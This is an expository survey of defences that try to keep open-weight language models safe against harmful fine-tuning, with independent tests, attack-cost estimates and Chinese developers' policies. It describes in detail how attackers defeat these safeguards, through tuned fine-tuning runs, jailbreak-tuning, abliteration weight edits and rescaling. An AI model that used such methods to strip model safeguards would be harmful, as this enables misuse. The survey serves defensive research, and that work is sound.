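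**RepNoise.** Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, try to remove the information a model would need to relearn harmful answers:

minimise over w: r(w) + λ₁n(w) − λ₂h(w)

The new term, n(w), measures how far the model's internal representations of harmful text are from random noise, so minimising it scrambles them. The minus sign before h(w) means training raises the harmful loss, while r(w) preserves general ability. Raising h(w) alone mostly changed the model's last layers and did not withstand stronger attacks. The scrambling has to reach the early layers. When the team kept the first ten layers fixed during the defence, an attack worked as well as it did on an undefended model.

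**TAR.** Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, simulate an attack during training and adjust the original weights so that the attack fails. With only one simulated step, the objective is approximately

minimise over w: r(w) − λh(w − α∇h(w))

The expression w − α∇h(w) gives the weights after the attacker's step, so TAR rewards a high harmful loss after the attack. The Booster paper uses this simplified form of TAR for comparison. TAR itself simulates 64-step attacks and also keeps the representations of harmless text close to their original values.

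**Booster.** Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, also simulate a step but penalise the drop in harmful loss:

minimise over w: f(w) + λ[h(w) − h(w − α∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

Dividing the gradient by its length makes the simulated step exactly α long, however steep the loss is. The term in square brackets is how much that step lowers the harmful loss. When this reduction is small, the attacker makes slow progress, at least at first.

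### A worked example

Suppose a model has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its harmful loss is h(w) = (w − 3)². The attacker wants to reach w = 3, where the harmful loss is zero.

At the start, h = 9 and the gradient is 2(0 − 3) = −6. A plain gradient step with step size 0.1 moves the weight to 0 + 0.1 × 6 = 0.6, where h = 2.4² = 5.76. A normalised step moves it by 0.1, to w = 0.1, where h = 2.9² = 8.41. The simplified TAR objective rewards raising h after the plain step above 5.76. Booster penalises the drop in h from the normalised step, which is 9 − 8.41 = 0.59.

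The two objectives favour different starting points.

| Starting weight | h at the start | h after one plain step (TAR rewards a high value) | Drop in h after one normalised step (Booster rewards a small drop) | h after ten plain steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16 | 10.24 | 0.79 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 9 | 5.76 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

TAR's added term favours w = −1, far from the attacker's target, and would favour an even more distant point if nothing limited it. A similar problem appeared in Booster's experiments when training directly rewarded a high harmful loss. The loss exploded, and the model repeated a single word whatever the prompt. Booster's added term favours w = 2, where the slope is gentle but the model is already close to harmful behaviour, so Booster depends on the safety loss f(w) to keep the model refusing. In Booster's measurements on Llama 2 7B, the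 harmful loss did start relatively low and then fell slowly.

The last column shows why resisting one step is not enough. Each plain step removes a fifth of the remaining distance to w = 3, so about 11% (0.8¹⁰) of the original distance is left after ten steps. By then, an attacker who started from −1 has a loss of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for one who started from 0, which is a negligible advantage for the defender.

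Tamirisa and colleagues saw the same problem in a real model. Rewarding a high harmful loss hindered the simulated attacker for only the first few steps. For dangerous knowledge, they instead rewarded high entropy, meaning that the attacked model spreads its predictions over many possible tokens. This eventually blocked the simulated attacker at every step. For refusals, they used a loss based on preferences between safe and harmful answers.

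The example fixes the shape of h and lets the defender choose only the starting point. Real defenders have an advantage that this leaves out, because a model with billions of weights may have starting points surrounded by very different slopes.

### What the four teams reported

The table gives one main result from each paper. The measures differ, so the rows don't rank the defences.

| Defence | Main institutions | Test after the attack | Without the defence | With the defence | Cost |
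|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | Georgia Institute of Technology | Harmful score of Llama 2 7B; 1,000 examples, 5% harmful | 52.6% | 42.8% | Safety training takes twice as long |
| RepNoise | Dalhousie University and others | Average harmfulness of Llama 2 7B's answers, from 0 to 1; 10,000 harmful examples | 0.73 | 0.12 | Accuracy on a general knowledge test falls from 46% to 45% |
| TAR | University of Illinois, Center for AI Safety and others | Accuracy of Llama 3 8B on questions related to biological weapons; average of 26 attacks | 70.5% | 35.2% | Accuracy on other subjects falls from 67.3% to 54.7% |
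| Booster | Georgia Institute of Technology | Harmful score of Llama 2 7B; 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 33.7% | 8.3% | Safety training takes over three times as long |

Vaccine's improvement is modest, and the defended model was not very safe even when the customer's data contained nothing harmful, with a harmful score of 42.4%. When a fifth of the data was harmful, Vaccine's advantage over ordinary safety training shrank to 3.4 percentage points. Training with larger disturbances lowered the harmful score but made the model worse at the customer's task. Huang and colleagues designed Vaccine for hosted fine-tuning, where the provider limits the training. The defence stays in published weights, but these tests don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who can keep training the model.

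Booster did much better in its own tests, and it raised the accuracy of the fine-tuned model slightly. It worked best on Qwen2-7B, where the harmful score fell from 25.5% to 1.6%. But the protection weakened as the customer uploaded more data. With 2,500 examples instead of 1,000, 10% of them harmful in both cases, Llama 2's score rose from 8.3% to 50.9%, against 75.3% without Booster. The method is also sensitive to its settings. Increasing the simulated step from 0.1 to 0.5 raised the score to 72.4%, far worse than with no defence. A provider needs few harmful examples to use the method, since 50 worked about as well as 5,000, although 20 did not.

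RepNoise and TAR are more relevant to open weights because they were designed for attackers who have the weights. In tests of RepNoise with six combinations of learning rate and data size, the defended model's harmfulness score never rose above 0.13. Legitimate users could still train the model. On five tasks of turning structured data into text, it did as well after fine-tuning as the original model.

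Rosati and colleagues also found that higher learning rates, more data or questions from a different dataset can defeat RepNoise. The defence generalised to types of harm left out of its training when the examples came from the same dataset, BeaverTails, but it failed when the attacker used questions from the dataset that Qi and colleagues had built for their 2023 attack. A real attacker is unlikely to use the defender's dataset. Harmless training may also weaken the defence. After fine-tuning on one of the five ordinary tasks, a small attack raised the model's harmfulness to 0.27, compared with 0.08 when the same attack came first.

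TAR works much better at suppressing weapons knowledge than at protecting refusals. The weapons questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing gives 25%. After 26 kinds of attack, most of them 500 steps long, the defended model averaged 35.2% on biology, compared with 61.3% for the best competing method. It averaged 27.1% on chemistry and 28.6% on cybersecurity, both close to guessing. But when Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR to protect refusals, attacks still succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for ordinary refusal training, and the model's conversation score fell from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

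TAR's biology version loses more than 12 percentage points in general knowledge. Someone choosing between free models would notice that loss, so a commercial developer would find it hard to accept. TAR also gave uneven protection against LoRA and similar methods that need little compute, which an attacker with little hardware would probably use.

The developers ran these tests themselves, and other researchers soon defeated both RepNoise and TAR in some settings. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, suggests that defences applied before release may share a weakness against attackers who adapt to them.

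### Collapse traps

Some researchers accept that an attacker can always change the weights, so they use a collapse trap, which makes the changed model useless. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, credit the idea to a 2023 proposal by Henderson and colleagues.

**CTRAP.** The Nankai University team started from a failure. It fine-tuned two versions of Llama 2 7B on 500 harmful examples, one defended with RepNoise and the other with a method that trains a model away from harmful answers. Both were safer at first, but after about 400 steps they were learning the harmful examples as well as an undefended model. Yi and colleagues concluded that erasing particular knowledge can't work while the model keeps its general ability to learn. They proposed removing that ability instead, but only if an attack takes place:

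minimise over w: f(w) + λc(w − α∇h(w))

In this version, the safety data behind f(w) includes ordinary helpful conversations as well as refusals. The collapse loss, c, measures how far the model is from answering everything with one fixed token, such as "error". It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gives "error" at each position in ordinary conversations. If p is one in a million throughout, c is about 13.8, and it falls to about 0.01 if p is 99%. The objective simulates one harmful fine-tuning step, as TAR and Booster do, and rewards a low collapse loss afterwards.

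After fine-tuning on 500 purely harmful examples, Gemma 2 9B had a harmful score of 65.5% without a defence and 11.3% with CTRAP. Vaccine, the next best defence in that test, left the score at 58%. In a sample answer after an attack, a model protected by CTRAP began a sentence and then repeated "error". Averaged over three models and both purely and partly harmful data, the harmful score was 4.0% with CTRAP and 25.1% without it. CTRAP protected Llama 2 least well, with an average score of 10.4% on purely harmful data.

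The CTRAP paper's plots show the collapse loss rising during harmful training. The paper presents this as evidence that the trap has worked, but by its own formula the loss should fall when a model collapses. The comparison with other defences also contains apparent copying errors: two different methods have identical scores for every share of harmful data, and two tables swap the averages for RepNoise and Booster. Neither problem changes CTRAP's scores, and the model's repeated output of "error" is direct evidence of collapse in at least one case.

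CTRAP seems to have little effect on accuracy for legitimate customers. Averaged over the three models, accuracy after harmless fine-tuning was 93.7% with CTRAP and 93.0% without it on sentiment classification, 84.9% and 85.6% on news classification, and 40.7% in both cases on school mathematics. However, Qwen2-7B's mathematics score was lower with CTRAP, at 57.5% compared with 60.5%. Safety training took 2.8 times as long with CTRAP.

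These accuracy figures come from clean data. A customer who accidentally uploads a few harmful examples might set off the trap and receive a damaged model. A host could screen the data and warn the customer, but someone fine-tuning a downloaded model would have no host to do this.

**SDD.** Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SDD*, at South China University of Technology, wrote explicitly for open weights. They assume that the attacker can use any data and any training method, so the defence has to be complete before release. It is also the simplest of the three traps. The developer pairs each harmful request with a well-written answer to something else, such as instructions for making coffee in reply to a question about killing someone, and then runs ordinary fine-tuning:

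minimise over w: the average of −log p(u | x)

where x is a harmful request, u is the unrelated answer, and p is the probability that the model gives u in reply to x.

Malicious fine-tuning makes harmful answers more likely and the model's original answers less likely. After ordinary safety training, the original answers are refusals, so the attacker loses nothing of value. SDD trains the model to give good, informative answers instead, and Chen and colleagues argue that suppressing these damages the model's ability to answer anything well. They report that general ability falls significantly after malicious fine-tuning but not after harmless fine-tuning.

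The theory supports this less firmly than the paper's wording suggests. It treats a language model as a simple classifier that selects useful and misleading features, and proves that the attacked model performs worse on general tasks under some parameter settings. It doesn't prove that every attack leads to those settings. Making a coffee recipe a less likely answer to a question about killing also doesn't obviously make it a less likely answer to a question about coffee. Only experiments can show whether the damage spreads that far.

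SDD also affects people who never fine-tune the model. If the model misclassifies a harmless question as harmful, the user will get an irrelevant answer instead of a refusal, with no indication of what went wrong.

**SEAM.** Wang, Zhu and Wang, at Stony Brook University in the United States, make harmful learning and ordinary ability pull in opposite directions. In the shared notation, and leaving out a logarithm that keeps the first term under control, their objective is

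minimise over w: −h(w) + λ₁f(w) + λ₂cos(∇h(w), ∇r(w))

The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of the harmful loss is ∇h = (2, 0) and the gradient of the loss on ordinary text is ∇r = (−1, 0), so the cosine is −1. An attacker's step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the weights by (−0.2, 0), which lowers the harmful loss by about 0.4 and raises the loss on ordinary text by about 0.2. If the gradients were at right angles, the same step would barely change the loss on ordinary text. The −h(w) term makes the attacker take more steps, so more damage builds up.

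Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who has the weights and can choose the learning rate and other settings. They report that weak attacks leave the defended model's harmfulness low, strong attacks make the model unusable, and legitimate users can still fine-tune it. They trained the defence on 4,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails and 4,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, and the attacks they tested also used BeaverTails. Given Rosati and colleagues' experience with a different question set, the defence would be worth testing on other data.

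A collapse trap offers limited protection when the attacker holds the weights, because the attacker keeps the original file and loses only the training time if a copy is ruined. The next attempt could use a lower learning rate, or mix ordinary text with the harmful examples so that training preserves general ability while it removes refusals. CTRAP tested mixed data, but in a hosted setting where the attacker couldn't adjust the training. A trap that survives many attempts would be valuable to a developer like Moonshot or Alibaba, which wants customers to build on its models, but if it sometimes collapsed honest customers' models, they would have a reason to choose a competitor's.

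### Gradient sealing

The more recent *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) aims to prevent a model from learning dangerous material it doesn't yet know. Its method tries to stop harmful training data from changing the weights that matter. The lead author works at the University of Macau, which the earlier count of mainland and Hong Kong institutions did not include.

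The method relies on units that can block gradients. A simple kind of unit in a neural network passes on positive inputs unchanged and turns negative inputs into zero. When the input is negative, a small change to it doesn't affect the output, so the gradient through the unit is zero and training can't adjust the weights behind it through that route. Modern language models use smoother versions of this rule, in which the gradient becomes very small instead of exactly zero.

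Before release, the developer trains a temporary copy of the model on examples of the forbidden subject and notes which units' inputs rise most. The developer then trains the original model to push those units' inputs well below zero whenever the forbidden subject comes up. This second round of training also suppresses the model's existing answers on the subject and preserves its performance on everything else.

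A small experiment supports the reasoning by showing that suppressing what a model says about a subject did little to stop it from learning more. The team took a version of Qwen3.5-2B that had never seen certain facts about 20 authors and applied older methods designed to make models forget. It then trained the models on related facts and measured how much of the text they could reproduce, on a scale from 0 to 1. One method lowered the starting score to 0.032, but training raised it to 0.257.

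The researchers then checked whether a trial run could predict where this learning would happen. Units that changed most in the trial also tended to change most in the real attack, with a correlation of 0.617. Blocking the gradient through the top 10% of units reduced learning by 24%, which confirms that those units matter, but the rest of the learning took place by other routes. The full method, tested on several families of models, resisted later training better than the older forgetting methods did.

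Li and colleagues also prove a bound on what an attacker can gain from one training step:

gain ≤ ηL‖g‖ + a remainder proportional to η²

Here η is the learning rate, L is the greatest rate at which the forbidden ability can change as the weights move, and g is the part of the attacker's gradient that affects that ability. Sealing makes g smaller. Like the simplified TAR and Booster objectives, the bound covers only one step, and an attacker can take thousands. An attacker who has the weights could also try to unseal the units first, for example by editing the weights so that the units' inputs become positive again.

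Like the main comparisons in TamperBench, the paper leaves out attacks that badly damage the model. It counts an attack as successful only if the model gains the forbidden ability and remains useful for ordinary tasks.

### Defences that need a provider

A host that runs the fine-tuning can intervene while it happens, for example by freezing the parts of the model most important for safety. Safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT) identifies a group of layers that help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and keeps their weights fixed while the customer's data changes the rest. However, the unfrozen layers may learn to work around the frozen ones. The Vaccine paper cites earlier evidence that restricting which weights can change is not enough to preserve safety.

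Restrictions can also prevent the customer's training from working. Huang, Hu and Liu tested a method that penalises changes to important weights instead of forbidding them. The harmful score stayed at 50.6% no matter how much of the data was harmful, but accuracy on the customer's task fell as low as 80.6%, compared with 94.2% under ordinary fine-tuning. When they combined Vaccine with a very strong penalty, the fine-tuned model got 54.4% of sentiment questions right, barely better than guessing "positive" or "negative" at random.

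Another approach adds a temporary LoRA adapter, previously trained on harmful data, while the customer's fine-tuning job runs. Because the model with the adapter already predicts harmful examples well, those examples change the main weights only slightly. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, this worked about as well as RepNoise at a low learning rate, but at a higher one the model's harmfulness score reached 0.66.

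Lisa, a defence from Georgia Tech, has the provider alternate between training steps on the customer's data and steps on safety examples, with a penalty for moving the weights far at each switch. In the Booster team's tests on Llama 2 7B, Lisa lowered the harmful score from 33.7% to 23.7% with 1,000 examples, and from 75.3% to 51.5% with 2,500. Booster did much better on the smaller dataset but only slightly better on the larger one. When the customer's task was following general instructions, Lisa did far better, at 14.3% against Booster's 36.7%, though the tuned model was less helpful. Lisa raised the memory needed for each customer's job from 40 to 45 gigabytes.

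A provider can also repair the model after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues point out in their survey that repeating the full safety training each time would be expensive and could undo the customer's fine-tuning, so repair methods try to change as little as possible. NLSR, or neuron-level safety realignment, compares the tuned model with a safe reference model and restores only the neurons that matter for safety and have changed most. This should preserve the customer's fine-tuning in the other neurons.

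Repair can be much harder after a deliberate attack, as the Chinese study HarmRLVR found with its tampered Llama 3. A host that finds a model in this state would do better to discard it and restore the version from before the customer's fine-tuning job.

None of these methods restrains an attacker who has downloaded the weights. But many people who fine-tune open models don't want to weaken the models' safety, and they control their own training, as a host does. A hospital that adapts Qwen to medical dialogues could use Lisa or NLSR to limit accidental damage, if the developer publishes suitable safety data or the hospital can find its own.

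## Independent tests of the defences

The researchers who proposed these defences ran most of the original tests, against attacks they had chosen. Other researchers have since attacked many of the defences, usually with more success.

### RepNoise and TAR in 2024

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Qi, Wei and colleagues at Princeton and Google retested RepNoise and TAR on the defended models that the defences' developers had published. They used only the kinds of attack that the developers had claimed the defences could resist, but changed small details.

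The original tests of RepNoise always used the attacker's training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran the attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the worst run left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one, so an attacker could beat the defence by trying again. Repeated attacks also defeated TAR. The defended model initially answered 25% of questions related to biological weapons correctly, the level expected from guessing, but each of three attacks from the original paper raised its score above 60% in at least one of five runs.

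TAR had seemed to work partly because the first few updates of an attack were so large that they wrecked the model. Starting training with smaller updates avoided this. The defence also had side effects that its inventors had not reported. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and the share of harmful answers on one general safety test rose from 4.3% to 18.8%. According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's inventors claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but in the abstract of the conference version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim resistance to hundreds of steps.

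### TamperBench

Reversals like these made it hard to compare defences, so Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same attacks on every model. They tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, five of them versions of Llama 3 8B with a defence built in.

Each model faced nine attacks. Six fine-tuned it on harmful examples. Of these, one updated all the weights, one used LoRA, one used examples in French, and three used forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds jailbreak-style wording to the examples. Two more attacks trained on harmless text from books to imitate accidental damage. The last altered the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

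For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, software ran 40 trials, using the results of earlier trials to choose the learning rate, prompt format and number of training steps (16 to 1,024) for later ones. Among trials in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test of knowledge and reasoning, the researchers reported the one with the highest harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1. MMLU-Pro alone seems an adequate check, because when its score fell by at least 10%, scores for conversation, mathematics, programming and following instructions each also fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases.

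Every model had a worst score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the strongest attack on 14 of the 21 models. It averaged 0.84, only slightly above ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights (0.82) and LoRA (0.81).

Qwen3 was the only Chinese family in the test, and its assistants scored slightly better than its base models. Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 across the malicious attacks, against 0.84 for its base version (lower is safer). Llama assistants tended to score worse than their base models. Much of the Qwen assistants' advantage came from weaker answers. After the attacks, the 8-billion-parameter assistant refused 11% of requests and its base version 10%, but the assistant's harmful answers were less specific and convincing. The smallest Qwen models also looked safer mainly because they wrote worse answers.

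The larger model was no more resistant than the smaller one. After LoRA training on 64 harmful examples, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81. The test included no DeepSeek, Kimi or GLM models, and no model close in size to the 2026 flagships.

Of the five ready-made defended models, only TAR noticeably lowered the worst score, from 0.88 to 0.76. Before any attack, that model scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro, against 45% for the undefended version. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to Llama 3 8B, its instruction-following version and Qwen3-8B, using the original papers' settings with a few changes.

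| Defence | Result under the malicious attacks |
|---|---|
| Booster, SDD, CRL, RSN-Tune | Average score within 0.04 of the undefended model on Qwen3-8B and the Llama assistant |
| TAR | Average fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama assistant; no effect on the other two models |
| Targeted Vaccine, CTRL | Average of at least 0.70 on the Llama models, whose MMLU-Pro scores had already fallen to between 7% and 9% |

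Faulty reimplementation does not seem to explain why the two Chinese defences, Targeted Vaccine and SDD, failed. When the TamperBench team replicated the hosted setting for which Targeted Vaccine was built, with 10% harmful data, their version of the defence held the harmful score of Llama 2 7B to 7%, better than the 15% originally reported. SDD had little effect until the team raised its learning rate to 40 times the published value. It then withstood training on ten harmful examples, and the model lost general ability when trained on 50 or 100, as SDD is designed to ensure. Both defences can therefore work against a limited attack, but not against one that an attacker has tuned.

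Booster shows the same contrast more sharply. Hossain and colleagues weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps with 2% harmful data, which resembles what a careless customer might upload to a hosting service, and tuned the defence against it. The defence lowered Qwen3-8B's score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but Llama 3 8B's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, every version scored at least 0.82.

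The TamperBench team was not fully independent. Samuel Simko had led the work on CRL, and Stephen Casper had led the work on LAT, one of the ready-made defences. Kellin Pelrine had helped invent jailbreak-tuning. But neither defence did well, and the main result would hold without jailbreak-tuning.

### Training for longer

An attacker who has the weights can also keep training. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) applied six defences to four models, including Qwen3-8B, then trained them on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes at each of three learning rates. The six defences included SDD and the Nankai team's CTRAP, which TamperBench had not covered.

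All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. The count alone is weak evidence, because it includes even slight increases. The comparison with undefended models is stronger evidence. On Llama 3.1 8B at the highest learning rate, all six defended models finished with harmfulness scores within 0.013 of the undefended model's.

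There were exceptions. A defence called VAA kept harmfulness low on the model Zephyr 7B throughout, and in several other runs harmfulness rose only as general ability fell, which is what a collapse trap is meant to achieve. Zloczower and colleagues attribute the general pattern to how researchers design defences. Each of the 15 they reviewed is designed for a limited attacker, such as one who takes a single simulated step, and nothing maintains the protection once training goes further.

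### Attacks without training

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) of Carnegie Mellon University defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B with TAR or SEAM, then tested two attacks on them that involve no fine-tuning. The first, abliteration, edits the weights directly to suppress the internal signal behind refusals. The second starts the model's answer with a few compliant words.

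Supplying the opening words had a modest effect, but editing the weights had a much larger one. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered before and after editing, on three sets of questions.

| Question set | No added defence | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13% → 85% | 2% → 73% | 5% → 26% |
| AdvBench | 5% → 97% | 0% → 96% | 4% → 62% |
| HarmBench | 7% → 97% | 1% → 93% | 29% → 33% |

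Only harmful training triggers SEAM's trap, and this attack involves none. A single edit lowered the SEAM model's accuracy on a general knowledge test only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

The rates in the table overstate the attack's success because they count a request as answered if any of 96 differently edited copies of the model answered it. With ten edits chosen in advance on separate questions, the attack still achieved 85% of the full rate on average. TAR's apparent advantage is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere reports a HarmBench rate of 77% for TAR, from what it describes as the same search, and a later experiment found a BeaverTails rate of 83%.

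Kuo and colleagues propose abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which simulates the edit during safety training and makes the edited copy worse at producing harmful answers. On the small model Gemma 3 1B, ART alone cut the edit's success rate from 93% to 49%, but it also made the model refuse 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Adding ART to SEAM cut the success rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR cut it from 76% to 55%.

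ART does not protect against fine-tuning, so it has to accompany another defence. On Llama 3.1 8B, TAR and ART together reduced the success rate of editing attacks from 99% to 67% and of fine-tuning attacks from 77% to 43%. These are the inventors' own figures, and they still give an attacker a good chance of success. *Fool's Gold* (2026) reports a similar limit for DDO, a defence that misleads attackers searching for the refusal signal. When attackers adapted their search, they succeeded 65% of the time.

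### A challenge to data filtering

Filtering the pretraining text had the best record of any defence, but Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) dispute the reason for that record in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They argue that two models can give identical answers and still learn at different speeds. Domenic Rosati also led the work on RepNoise.

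A model with two weights shows how. Suppose its output is their product, uv, and training lowers the error ½(uv − t)², where t is the target. One small step with learning rate η changes the output by about

η(t − uv)(u² + v²)

If u and v are both 1, the last factor is 2. If u is 10 and v is 0.1, the output is still 1 but the factor is about 100, so the output moves 50 times as fast.

Rosati and colleagues applied this kind of rescaling to two of the Deep Ignorance models, one filtered and one unfiltered. They then trained both for 293 steps on questions about hazardous biology.

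| Model | Accuracy on the training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling eliminated the filtered model's deficit on the training questions and more than halved it on unseen ones. Slowing the unfiltered model's learning made it look as resistant as the filtered one, though it had lost no knowledge. The paper also proves that, because rescaling leaves the information in a model unchanged, any guarantee of slow relearning that rests only on missing information must also hold for the fastest-learning rescaled version.

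The paper suggests that filtering may add little or no resistance, which is more than the experiment supports. The experiment used three runs per model and plain gradient descent. Most fine-tuning software instead adapts the step size for each weight, which could change the effect. The runs were also much shorter than the 10,000-step attacks that the filtered models originally withstood. Still, slow relearning no longer proves that the knowledge is missing.

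### What remains untested

An attacker might not need to restore missing knowledge if the model can look it up. The filtered models could use dangerous documents supplied in the prompt, and developers increasingly give models tools for searching the web. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of whether a large model with search tools but no knowledge of a subject performs as well as one that has that knowledge. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, so a model without the knowledge may still be at a disadvantage. Some unlearning methods did stop models from using supplied documents, but tampering reversed the effect.

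Most tests also concentrate on fine-tuning. Merging a model with another, deleting some of its weights, storing its weights at lower precision or training a new model on its answers can each weaken safety. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have yet to test tamper-resistant models systematically against attackers who use these methods. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* adds that people who run a model privately may not need to change its weights, because they can manipulate its prompts or internal representations with far fewer resources.

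### How much the defences raise an attacker's cost

Developers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. According to Casper and colleagues, outside testers have confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper (2025) credited curating training data with roughly a tenfold improvement, although a later result from Rosati and colleagues puts that figure in doubt.

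Fine-tuning for several hundred steps costs very little. TamperBench's longest attack processed about 16,000 examples. If each had 500 tokens, the total would be 8 million tokens, which would cost about ¥49 at Alibaba Cloud's price for fine-tuning Qwen3-8B. All 40 trials at that length would cost less than ¥2,000, excluding the cost of testing the results. Even if a defence made an attack on a model of this size take ten times as long, most people could still afford it.

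In these tests, no defence of refusals made attacks much harder in general. TAR makes some attacks less successful but greatly reduces the model's general ability. Booster can stop a short attack that uses little harmful data, especially on Qwen3-8B, but hardly affects a longer one. SDD and Targeted Vaccine gave no useful protection against a tuned attack.

For specialised knowledge, computing again costs less than data. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the EA Forum, estimates that the 10,000-step attack on the filtered models cost about $200, a tiny fraction of the cost of the biology data. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether the need for data would hinder attackers in practice.

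Some newer work tries to make training itself slower for attackers. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) describes a model that runs at nearly normal speed with software its publisher supplies. That software can't train the model, so an attacker has to use slower methods. The only results available so far are the inventors' own.

### Is partial protection worth having?

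Qi and colleagues criticise RepNoise and TAR, but they think a limited defence can be useful if its developers state the limits. They compare this to a burglary rating for safes, which certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A model with a similar rating might stay safe when an honest customer fine-tunes it. TamperBench offers some support for this. CRL did not protect Llama 3 8B against malicious attacks, but it lowered the average score after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26.

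Another argument is that a delay gives society time to prepare other protections, such as defences against biological attacks. The EA Forum post accepts this aim but argues that current methods are unlikely to achieve it. If the cost of a given amount of training falls by a factor of d each year, a safeguard must cost an attacker B × dⁿ dollars to remove today in order to cost B dollars to remove in n years. The post estimates d at 4.2 by combining estimates of cheaper hardware and better algorithms. At that rate, keeping the cost above $10,000 for three years would require a safeguard that costs about $740,000 to remove now. With hardware improvements alone, d is 1.4 and the required cost is about $27,000, still more than 100 times the $200 estimate. Larger models might cost more to attack, but the post reports finding no published measurements of how resistance changes with model size.

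The case against partial protection is strongest for refusals, because one successful attacker can share the modified model. Casper counted about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had fine-tuned to remove safeguards. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of abliterated versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss appeared after its release. People who download these copies don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, so a defence that makes the first removal take ten times as much work does little to limit later misuse.

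A weak defence can also do harm if people trust it. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying too heavily on current methods. A developer who believed TAR's original figures might have released a model it would otherwise have withheld. The loss of general ability affects every user, including those who would never tamper with the model.

Partial protection therefore makes most sense for a host that limits how its customers train models, or for a developer that wants to reduce accidental damage without making its model much less capable. It may also be worth using to keep dangerous knowledge from attackers who would struggle to find it elsewhere. None of the defences tested so far does much more than briefly delay the removal of refusals from a popular model whose weights anyone can download.

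## What Chinese developers and regulators did about tampering

No tested defence reliably preserves a model's refusals once its weights are published, so a developer's main choices are what to train the model on, how to test it, and whether to publish it. In 2026 Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek each changed their practice or policy on at least one of these. Chinese regulation has focused on AI services and has had less effect on whether developers publish weights.

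### DeepSeek's 2025 warning

Eight months after releasing R1, DeepSeek warned in its September 2025 *Nature* paper on the model that further fine-tuning could compromise a public model's built-in protections. Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025) called DeepSeek the first major AI company to publish peer-reviewed research on the safety risks of its own models. The company had tested R1 and the V3 base model with standard benchmarks and its own methods.

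The *Nature* paper rates R1's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and better when DeepSeek's risk controls are running. Those controls are part of DeepSeek's hosted service, so people who download R1 don't get them. The paper mentions the fine-tuning risk but doesn't measure it. R1's weights had already been available for months when the paper was published.

### Changes at Moonshot and Z.ai

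Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing cyberattack material from its training. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%, so the score still rose by 48 percentage points, more than four-fifths of the 57.5 points it would have risen without the removal.

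These scores describe the model before any tampering. An attacker could fine-tune K3.1 Pro on the kind of material that Moonshot removed, and the scores don't show how much of the lost ability would return. The attacker would at least need that material and enough hardware for so large a model.

Z.ai staged the release of GLM-5.3 and delayed the weights, citing safety concerns about the model's skill at finding security vulnerabilities. Such a delay does nothing to hinder fine-tuning once the weights are out. Its length is also weak evidence of unusual caution, because Moonshot's delays in 2026 were almost as long.

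Alibaba and Tencent have announced similar plans. Both said they would reduce their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, to limit the risk of releasing weights, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026).

### DeepSeek's December 2026 policy

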